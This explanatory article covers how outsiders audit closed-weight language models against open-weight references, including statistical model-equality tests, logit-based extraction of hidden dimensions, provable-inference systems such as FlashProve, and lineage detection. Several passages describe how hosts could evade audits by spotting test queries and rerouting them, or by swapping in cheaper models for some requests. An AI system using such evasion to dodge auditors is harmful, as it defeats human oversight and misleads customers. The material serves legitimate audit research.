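# Auditing closed-weight AI models by comparing them with open ones

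## What can an auditor see of a closed model, and why compare it with an open one?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Its output depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and runs the model only on servers it controls or trusts. Everyone else uses the model through a chat window or an API, the interface through which programs send prompts to a hosted model and receive its answers. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so anyone can download, run, inspect and modify them.

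Auditors test a model against criteria they set beforehand, such as whether it complies with a law or does what its developer claims. An outside auditor has no more access than a paying customer. A contracted auditor gets more access under an agreement with the provider, the company that serves the model. Providers also audit their own models, with full access.

An outside auditor cannot see most of a closed model. One way around this is to compare it with an open model, called the reference model. How much the auditor can prove this way depends on what they can see of the closed model and how the two models are related.

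### From a prompt to an answer

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for the first Llama models and about 100,000 for GPT-4. The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations or internal representations, contain whatever the model has extracted from the prompt, mostly in a form that no person can read directly.

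At the end of the stack stands one last list, the hidden state h. Its length d is the model's hidden dimension, between 4,096 and 8,192 in those Llama models. A single matrix W turns the hidden state into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W·h

The scores z are the logits. A function by the name of softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

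Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws one of the three, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

Many APIs that report probabilities give them as logarithms, called log-probabilities. In the example, these are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them are the same as those between the logits, but the logits' overall level is lost, because adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An auditor can subtract the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes" to get the log-odds, which measure precisely how far the model leans towards one answer, even when its text would be "yes" every time.

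Two things complicate audits. Many current models write a long working text before they answer, and the customer may never see it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes this text as internal reasoning tokens that come before the response. Providers also usually surround the model with hidden instructions, input and output filters, web search and other tools, so the answer a customer reads comes from the whole system.

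Through an API, an auditor can control or observe only a few parts of this chain. The auditor chooses the prompt, apart from any hidden instructions the provider adds, and receives the final text. Some APIs also return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies examples and the provider trains the model further on them. The customer can then query the altered model but does not receive its weights. Activations remain hidden, as do complete logits, which no production API known to Carlini and colleagues returned.

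### Three relations between a closed model and an open one

A closed model may be an open model running on someone else's machines. When a company rents out access to a well-known open-weight model, customers have only the company's word that the server is running that model. In principle, an auditor can settle the question by downloading the original and checking whether the service behaves like it. If it does, what is known about the open model's internals also applies to the hosted copy, though not to the filters and instructions around it.

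Someone may also have made the closed model by further training the open one, which is then its base model. In that case an auditor can ask whether the closed model did start from that base, and what the further training changed. The first question matters to a developer who suspects that a competitor has used its model in breach of the licence. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gives this kind of abuse as one reason why outsiders need auditing tools. The second question matters to everyone else. If the base model answers a political question evenly and the closed model does not, the cause is probably something that happened after the closed model's developer downloaded the base model.

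In the remaining case, the two models have no common ancestor but are similar in ability. Auditors can still compare their behaviour, and a difference shows that the closed model's behaviour is not an inevitable result of being a good language model. More ambitiously, researchers can study the open model's internals as a surrogate, hoping that their findings transfer to the closed one. Past attacks give some encouragement for this approach. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. But a prompt that works against both models does not prove that they fail for the same internal reason.

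An auditor often does not know which of these relations holds. It makes sense to settle identity and origin first, because they determine how much the auditor can assume about the closed model from what is true of the open one.

### What each level of access permits

Casper and colleagues sort access into black-box (queries only), grey-box (some internal information, such as probabilities), white-box (all internal information) and outside-the-box (documents, data and code from development). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) separates fine-tuning from full access to the weights. The table combines the two schemes.

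| Access | Who normally has it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Any customer | Running test sets; searching for prompts that cause failures, by hand or automatically; trying out attacks computed on an open model |
| Text with top log-probabilities | Customers, on the APIs and models that offer them | Measuring how strongly the model prefers one answer to another; letting those numbers guide the search for failures |
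| Fine-tuning access | Customers whom the provider admits; contracted auditors if the agreement says so | Training the model on chosen examples to see which abilities or habits surface |
| Activations and weights | The provider's staff; contracted auditors if the agreement says so; for an open-weight model, everyone | Computing attacks directly from the network; reading and altering internal representations; studying the model apart from its filters |
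| Documents about training and deployment | The provider; contracted auditors in part; the public through summaries such as model cards | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision; seeing what the developer has already tested; directing new tests at the gaps |

The first four rows are roughly levels of access, where each higher level includes the lower ones. As Cen and Alur point out, anyone with the weights can compute the log-probabilities, and anyone with the log-probabilities also has the text. The documents are a separate kind of access, because a person can have all of a model's weights without knowing what text it was trained on.

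The company under audit mostly decides how much access an auditor gets. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) makes this complaint about algorithm audits in general. It also simulates restricted audits of two small classifiers, one that predicts reoffending and one that predicts healthcare coverage. Reducing or anonymising the data that auditors received could sharply raise the error in their estimates of unequal treatment. Auditing these classifiers is far easier than auditing a language model.

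### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues think that queries alone are too little for a rigorous audit. Their basic point is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so queries can show that a failure exists but not that none does. The result also depends on which prompts the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the flaw. An auditor limited to queries also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Asking the model to explain itself does not help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match the computation that produced the answer.

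An auditor with access to a model's weights can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output, and can follow them towards a failure instead of guessing. Access to the internals also helps with questions unrelated to attacks. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users who mention their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which it does not. If the activations are available, the auditor can train a classifier on them to guess whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier cannot tell, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

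The example is good, but its evidence is less solid than it looks. A classifier may fail because it is too weak, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect. Even if a classifier succeeds, that proves little about whether the model panders, since a model can represent a user's politics without pandering to them.

Giving auditors deep access to a model might leak its weights and the provider's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three arrangements to address this risk. Auditors could run analyses remotely on the provider's servers without being able to copy the parameters, which the paper calls de facto white-box access. They could work in secure rooms on the provider's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could also bind auditors, as they bind financial auditors. The remote arrangement is the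 least mature of the three. Casper and colleagues describe designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem.

Cen and Alur ask what auditors can establish about a deployed system from each kind of access. Training data establishes little, because the same data can yield models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, and the same is true of the training procedure and of the architecture without its weights. Auditors therefore need to examine the trained model itself, and querying it is the least intrusive way to do so. They compare querying to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every part. Queries also expose no trade secrets, can test situations that have not yet arisen, and can be reused on the next model even if the developer has redesigned its internals. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least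 black-box access.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that queries are not always enough and cannot reveal what a developer intended, and that log-probabilities or related open-source models can fill some of the gaps. One of their examples supports the case for using documents. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional posts. Cen and Alur suggest that an early look at that setting might have made the company reconsider it.

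Casper and colleagues still disagree with Cen and Alur about where an audit should start. Cen and Alur would frame the audit as a statistical hypothesis test, fix the presumption and the tolerable rate of false alarms, and then ask for whatever extra access the test needs. This suits a regulator with a definite rule to enforce. Casper and colleagues have the stronger position when the goal is to find unknown faults, because nobody can write down in advance a hypothesis about a failure no one has imagined.

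The results of a black-box audit reflect how the system behaves in practice only if the provider serves the auditor the same model as everyone else and keeps serving it after the audit. Cen and Alur also claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect this behavior, which is too strong.

### What scientists cannot infer from a closed model

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines this weakness in science rather than regulation and identifies three problems.

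One problem with auditing closed models is that providers change them, sometimes without announcing it. A result about a model is useful only if the name still refers to the same model next month. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half of that comparison, because neither version is still available.

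Another problem is that an outsider cannot tell which parts of a closed system are responsible for its answers. If the system does arithmetic well, the language model may be good at arithmetic, or the provider may have attached a calculator. Hidden instructions, filters and the method of sampling tokens also affect the answer. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for researchers to solve this problem themselves.

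The last is the restriction of information. Their example is a sentence about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. The test is whether a model gives "leaves", which is odd but possible, a higher probability than "water", which is impossible. An auditor can read both probabilities from an open model, but typically gets only the word that a closed model would have written, which may be neither. Asking the closed model in plain language which ending makes more sense is a different test, because a model cannot directly observe its own probabilities, and larger and more heavily fine-tuned models may have an advantage in answering questions.

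They conclude that closed models in their present form are unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or explains models, and that studying the mechanisms inside them is impossible from outside. They allow two main exceptions for claims about the models themselves: existence proofs, which show that a system did a certain thing at least once, and research on how a deployed product affects people.

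The exceptions matter more to auditors than to scientists. A single documented counterexample disproves a provider's claim that its model never gives out a certain kind of instruction, whichever version or component was at fault. But "We tested it and found nothing" is a claim about future behaviour, so all three problems apply to it. An open reference model helps because its weights do not change. The auditor can keep a copy, run the same prompts a year later and check whether the test still works.

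### What the APIs expose now

How serious the three problems are depends on what access providers offer, and they have been cutting back some of it. OpenAI's developer documentation from autumn 2026 describes its access in fair detail.

Developers can still request log-probabilities for each token of the answer text, and for likely alternatives, according to *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's Responses API. It is less certain whether a particular model supports the request. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, contains an error message from the GPT-5 series saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them from both models after switching reasoning off, but lost them again when asking for answers in a fixed data format.

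Users have reported that earlier OpenAI models return log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot. If the reported rule still applies, an outside auditor can't get log-probabilities from Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. Sending one request to each model would settle this.

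An auditor cannot read the full reasoning of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI's API returns reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, which a program can pass back to the model in a later request, though OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* mentions summaries that developers can read. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read its full reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the company's hosted models will not offer this for the time being. OpenAI began hiding reasoning in 2024 with its o1 models and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. He objected that hiding it prevents developers from seeing how a prompt led to an answer.

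Auditors can test fixed versions of some closed models, but only for a limited time. Many OpenAI models have a dated name that researchers can cite, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. That GPT-5 version shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name, and anyone without special arrangements will then be unable to check an audit of it. Other model names have no date. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists gpt-5.6 as an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's default version as gpt-6-astra. If OpenAI changed the model behind that name, researchers could not tell from the name.

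OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning of its models. It closed its self-serve platform to new customers on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs either. The choice of models was already narrow. A user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another forum thread, names only GPT-4.1 variants for ordinary fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, shut down on 14 January 2027. Outside auditors of OpenAI's models therefore have limited time left to run experiments that rely on this service.

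Michaelov and colleagues give less detail about Anthropic and Google. The APIs of both companies, like OpenAI's, lack fully deterministic generation, so identical requests can produce different answers. Anthropic is one of the few companies that publish any part of the hidden instructions behind their chat products. Some closed models, but far from all, return probabilities for the text they produce. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider reveals its internal states. The pillow test requires looking up the probability of a token the user chooses. They know of no closed model that has allowed this since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs.

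### Why providers withhold the logits

Providers withhold complete logits partly because of their size. For GPT-4, they would run to about 100,000 numbers for each token of the answer, which is a lot to compute with and send. Complete outputs also help others train an imitation of the model, as Finlayson and colleagues note. In March 2024, two groups working at the same time showed that logits also reveal facts about the model that its provider has chosen not to publish.

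The reason is that z = W·h, so the d numbers in the hidden state determine all the logits, however many there are. A point on a flat sheet of paper hanging in a room has three coordinates, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet. Someone who knows the positions of enough points can work out that they lie on a sheet and how it is tilted. A model's logits lie on a similar "sheet" with d directions instead of two, where d is the hidden dimension. Its tilt depends on W, which differs from model to model.

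Carlini and colleagues first tested this method on six open models, whose true dimensions were known. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true dimension. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, and on closer inspection found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. Without open models to test on, nobody could have known whether to trust the method on a closed one. With OpenAI's permission, they then confirmed dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Finlayson and colleagues estimated about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

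A model's hidden dimension only hints at its overall size, and Carlini and colleagues stress that they recovered only a small part of the model. They were concerned that later work might extend the method. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to make such extraction harder or more expensive.

Finlayson and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the same mathematics. Because the tilt is particular to a model, it works as a signature that an outsider could use to tell which model produced an output, and to notice when a provider had changed a model without saying so. They urged providers to treat this as a feature and leave it in place, since it lets customers check what they are paying for. Their case is strong when it comes to identifying models, because the signature would do that more directly than reading any amount of a model's prose. Providers have so far preferred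 to protect the secret, so outside auditors must identify models from text and whatever log-probabilities they can still get.

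## Is the model being served the one its provider names?

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that an audit's results no longer hold once customers get a modified version of the model the auditor tested.

The company running a model can change it in many ways, most of which save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the common ones. The company can quantise the weights, storing each with fewer bits and so less precisely. It can switch to a smaller model when its servers are busy, skip some layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, shorten the reasoning or send back a stored answer to a similar question. Further training is more worrying for a safety audit, since it can change what a model refuses to do. There are also innocent causes, such as hosts implementing the sampling settings wrongly (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024,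 *Model Equality Testing*).

Reading the replies does not help much in identifying the model, because a cheaper model also writes fluent text. Anthropic gives this as a reason not to judge a model's identity by the quality of its replies, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

It is easiest to check which model a provider is serving when the named model is open-weight, because the auditor can run the original too. Even the same model rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so the auditor has to collect many answers from each side and use a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

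Such a test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the host is serving the original. The auditor then computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the two collections become less alike. Chance alone will produce some difference, so the auditor also computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An auditor who accuses a host only when the p-value is below 5% will wrongly accuse an honest host in at most 5% of tests. The chance that a host is honest also depends on how common dishonest hosts are, so a p-value of 3% does not mean that this chance is 3%.

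Gao and colleagues use a statistic called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel, a function k that gives a similarity score to any two answers to the same prompt. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ

Let p and p′ be two independent answers from the reference model, and q and q′ two from the API. With E for the average over all possible answers,

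MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

If the API serves the reference model, its answers resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble one another, and the result is zero. The auditor cannot know the true averages, so they estimate each one from the pairs of answers in the sample, without comparing any answer with itself. If there are several prompts, they also average over the prompts.

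In a small invented example, the prompt is "The ferry leaves", and each word of the answer counts as one token. The auditor draws five answers from the reference model and five from the API. The reference model gives "early every morning" all five times. The API gives that answer once and "early every evening" four times. Two identical answers score 3, and two different ones score 2 because they share only their first two words.

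- Within the reference sample, every pair scores 3, so the average is 3.
- Within the API sample, six of the ten pairs are identical and four are not, so the average is (6·3 + 4·2)/10 = 2.6.
- Between the samples, each reference answer matches one API answer completely and four partly, so the average is (3 + 4·2)/5 = 2.2.

The estimated MMD is 3 + 2.6 − 2·2.2 = 1.2. To find the p-value, the auditor pools the ten answers and reassigns the labels "reference" and "API" at random, five of each. If the null hypothesis is true, the original labels are arbitrary, and all 252 possible assignments are equally likely. Only 12 of them give a value as high as 1.2, the ones that put all four "evening" answers under the same label. The p-value is therefore 12/252, or about 4.8%, and the auditor would narrowly reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. If one more of the API's answers had ended in "morning",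 the p-value would have been about 17%.

Real samples can be shuffled into two groups in far too many ways to try them all, so a program tries a random selection. Instead of shuffling, an auditor who has the reference weights can draw fresh pairs of samples from the reference model and see how large the MMD gets when the models are the same. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each test in their main simulations.

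They chose this kernel because it works with few samples. A kernel that matches only identical answers would detect any difference given enough data, but long answers almost never repeat, so a small sample contains almost no matches. Counting the positions where answers agree can miss some differences, however. Suppose one model writes "early morning" and "late evening" half the time each, and another does the same with "early evening" and "late morning". Both models use each word equally often in each position, so the MMD is zero, even though they never give the same answer.

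### How well the test works

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five Llama and Mistral models, comparing each full-precision original with three less precise versions and one watermarked version. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a company recognise its own model's text. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages as prompts and cut each answer off at 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power, the rate at which it detected a real difference, was 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting 16-bit weights, the mildest form of compression.

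The fine-tuning result matters most for safety audits. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B further on 1,000 examples, and after a single pass the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia fragments. An auditor may therefore be able to tell that a host has retrained a model without having to guess the training data. The test could still miss a change that shows up only on rare prompts.

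Complete substitution was easier to detect. The test detected swaps among 13 models from several developers with 100% power, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, where an endpoint is one company's service for one of four Llama models. Many hosts routinely use 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision model and the 16-bit one. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

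The failed tests do not show what the hosts did. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original model's, which could be due to a wrong sampling setting or altered weights. Checking whether a substitute was derived from the original requires a different kind of test. A large MMD also does not always mean worse answers. On a coding benchmark, the MMD between two versions was only moderately correlated with the difference in their accuracy.

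Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that Together did not learn of the work before its release. The results are also two years old, and companies can change their services at any time. The paper's lasting contribution is its method, which lets a customer with a small budget and a copy of the weights check a host.

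### Hiding the test from the host

A host that wants to cheat can try to recognise auditors' requests and route them to the genuine model. The 2024 test sends the same prompt about ten times, and a host could look for that repetition.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed with this sort of host in mind. The auditor again needs an authentic local copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the API and, say, 99 from the local copy, gives every answer a numerical score, and records where the API's answer ranks among the 100. If the API is serving the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. If the host has quantised or retrained the model, its answers may score unusually high or low, which makes the ranks cluster. A standard test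 for uniformity turns the clustering into a p-value.

A rank test needs only one API answer per prompt, so the auditor never has to repeat a question and can choose questions that look like ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues say their method avoids detectable query patterns, which makes it robust against hosts that reroute requests or mix in genuine answers once they spot a test. They report that it has more statistical power than earlier methods for the same small number of queries. Their trials covered quantisation, harmful fine-tuning, complete substitution of the model, and jailbreak prompts, which get a model to ignore its safety training.

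A host can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Because the MMD is a squared distance, substituting it for one request in ten produces only a hundredth of the MMD that substituting it for every request would. Song thinks nobody can detect substitution at low rates from the text alone. A statistical test therefore limits how much a host can cheat, but cannot rule out cheating altogether.

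### Comparing a closed model with its own past

Both tests need a trusted copy of the model, and for a closed model only the provider has one. An outside auditor can still check whether the model has changed by saving a set of the API's answers at the time of the audit as the reference sample, then later testing whether new answers follow the same distribution. Gao and colleagues suggest this use of their test. The general approach is called behavioural shift auditing.

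The auditor can compare one behaviour instead of the whole text. If the audit was about insulting replies, a classifier can score each answer for toxicity, and the auditor can then compare the old and new scores. This ignores harmless changes of style that would set off a test of the whole text, but it also ignores every other behaviour, so the auditor has to score whatever the original audit was about. They can also decide beforehand how much drift to tolerate and raise the alarm only when the change exceeds that amount.

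Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. An auditor who runs an independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the provider changes nothing. Sequential tests add up the evidence as new answers arrive and keep the total false-alarm rate at the chosen level, however often the auditor checks.

This approach suits a model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose default name has no date in it. An auditor can use it to establish that the model behind the name no longer behaves as it did, which is a good reason to repeat the audit. However, the auditor cannot use it to establish that the model was the right one to begin with. If the provider had already quantised the model before the auditor's first query, every later test would confirm that it was still serving the quantised version. The auditor also cannot tell from an alarm whether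 the model got better or worse, or whether the provider replaced it or gave it a new hidden instruction.

### Proving which weights produced a reply

A cooperative provider can offer much stronger evidence. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve and a technical paper, *FlashProve: Hash-based proofs of LLM inference at 400 billion parameters*. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic had earlier committed publicly to building such a prototype. *AViD Workshop 2026* says developers might want one for themselves because it would help them detect insiders who tamper with a model.

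The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a file computed from them that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can recover the weights from the commitment, and the provider cannot later pass off different weights as the committed ones. After replying to a prompt, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights produce that reply. A customer's computer can check the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply without having the weights.

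The customer's computer cannot redo the whole calculation, so the proof has to make any error easy to find. FlashProve does this with an error-correcting code, which turns the intermediate numbers of the calculation into a longer string so that changing a single number changes most of the string. The prover must fix the string before the checker picks random positions to examine. If the calculation is wrong, a modest number of positions will almost certainly reveal the error. Random masking prevents those positions from revealing the weights.

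Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these costs:

| Step | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Downloads for the customer | 6.5 MB for the commitment, then about 18.78 MB for each proof of a 1,024-token request |
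| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor |
| Overhead per GPU | About 72 times across runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

The overhead is measured against vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the comparison is with the time vLLM takes to process prompts. Processing a prompt usually takes less time per token than writing a reply, because the model can handle all the prompt's tokens at once, so the overhead relative to a whole conversation would probably be lower.

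Even so, FlashProve is much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve takes about nine seconds of GPU time to prove the same number.

Proving every reply at 72 times the usual cost would be hard to justify commercially, but a customer could ask for proofs of a few past replies chosen at random. If a provider has used another model for 5% of its replies and cannot produce valid proofs for them, a customer who asks for 50 proofs has a 92% chance of catching at least one. This works only if the provider does not know in advance which replies the customer will pick.

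### What a valid proof leaves open

Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype and acknowledges many limits. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens, which is short for a conversation and far too short for most reasoning models. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

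The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast verifier, written in C++, has given the same result as the slow one, written in Lean, on every test proof, but it has no formal guarantee.

For an audit, the most serious limit is that FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of the model, while servers normally use floating-point arithmetic. FlashProve uses integers because an exact proof needs an exact calculation. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding depends on the order of the operations, so the same input can give slightly different results. By default, the integer version also always takes the highest-scoring token.

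The integer and 16-bit versions are similar but not the same. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. In a test Ticong describes, none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's first choice at every position. To use FlashProve this way, a provider would have to serve the integer version to its customers, and the auditor would have to test that version too.

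Solberg, who built a rival system, also points out that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default. It shows that the committed model would have chosen this token to follow the preceding text. That is weak evidence about a whole reply, because if the integer and 16-bit versions agree on more than nine tokens in ten, a slightly compressed substitute would also pass a one-token check most of the time. An optional setting checks every token of the reply, with no measurable loss of speed according to Ticong, but it accepts some tokens that are not the model's first choice. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and the proof still passes if a provider cuts a reply short.

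Rival designs fix some of these problems but create others. Solberg's Sable proves every token of a reply, including the random sampling and the decision to stop, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so in its present form Sable suits only open-weight models. Song's FlashProve-Next checks random parts of the ordinary floating-point calculation, which would let a provider keep its normal software. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation for every reply and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation. Each paper has a single author, who is reporting on their own system.

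Some alternatives require fewer resources but depend on trust in another party. Some chips can sign a statement about which software they ran, though Song objects that customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A contracted auditor could rerun a reply and compare the results using the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, none of which an ordinary customer of a closed model has.

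Even a complete proof would show only which weights produced a reply, not whether they are safe. A provider can also commit to any weights and give them any name, so the auditor has to link the commitment to the named model by demanding proofs during the audit and citing the commitment in the report. Customers can then compare it with their own. Claude's customers cannot do this yet. Ticong found no announcement of plans to build FlashProve into Anthropic's commercial services, and FlashProve's GitHub page describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact.

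## Can an outsider tell that a closed model was built on an open one?

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, released its own closed-weight coding model, Composer 2. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributes the model's gains to the company's "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means giving an existing model more of the general training it started with. The post does not name the existing model.

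A developer who posts as Fynn found the name within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet. One outgoing request contained the identifier accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, and Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon did so again.

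Lee Robinson, Cursor's head of developer education, confirmed the finding the same day. He said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others. Dataconomy reproduces these posts of 20 March. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes further training, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Composer 2.5 has the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

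### A label, an admission and a tokenizer

The identifier was convincing evidence because nobody at Cursor had a reason to put a rival's name on the company's own model where customers were not meant to look. But it was only text, and whoever chose it could have chosen something else. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. Fynn found it because of an oversight, which auditors cannot rely on, since a provider that gives its models neutral names leaves no such trace.

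Cursor's admission is better evidence, because the company had a motive to keep quiet and Moonshot gave the same account. Unlike the label, the admission also included how much training Cursor added, but no outsider can check that figure.

Auditors who have neither a leak nor an admission often examine the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Developers' tokenizers cut the same text differently. APIs charge by the token, so most report the number of tokens in a prompt. Two services with the same tokenizer should report the same counts, apart from a fixed number of extra tokens for hidden instructions. If three texts come to 12, 30 and 45 tokens on one service and 19, 37 and 52 on another, the constant difference of seven suggests a shared tokenizer. Average token size is much too coarse for this purpose, so the statement in Cursor's launch post that Composer's tokens are similar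 in size to those of GPT models doesn't show that they share a tokenizer.

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether matching token counts identify a model's family. Chen sent 30 texts on three occasions to each of 24 pairs of models on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Each pair's score was the share of texts for which the gap between the two models' token counts was the most common one for that pair. On the first 12 pairs, a threshold of 0.725 perfectly separated models of the same family from unrelated ones.

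The method did much worse on the other 12 pairs, which Chen had held out. Six dropped out because the services refused requests or left out the counts. Of the remaining six, the test classified both unrelated pairs correctly but missed two of the four related ones. One of the missed pairs was the dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43, while the undated versions had scored 0.79 in the first half of the study. Chen took his family labels from the models' public names, so nobody knows for certain which pairs share weights.

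Matching token counts can mislead in the other direction too, because a developer can train an entirely new model with a tokenizer that someone else has published. When an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026, testers first suspected the Chinese company Zhipu, partly because of matching token counts, according to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*. Speculation moved to Microsoft after it emerged that the model used cl100k_base, a tokenizer from OpenAI. But OpenAI has published that tokenizer, so its use is also weak evidence of who built the model.

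### Comparing next words with a suspected base

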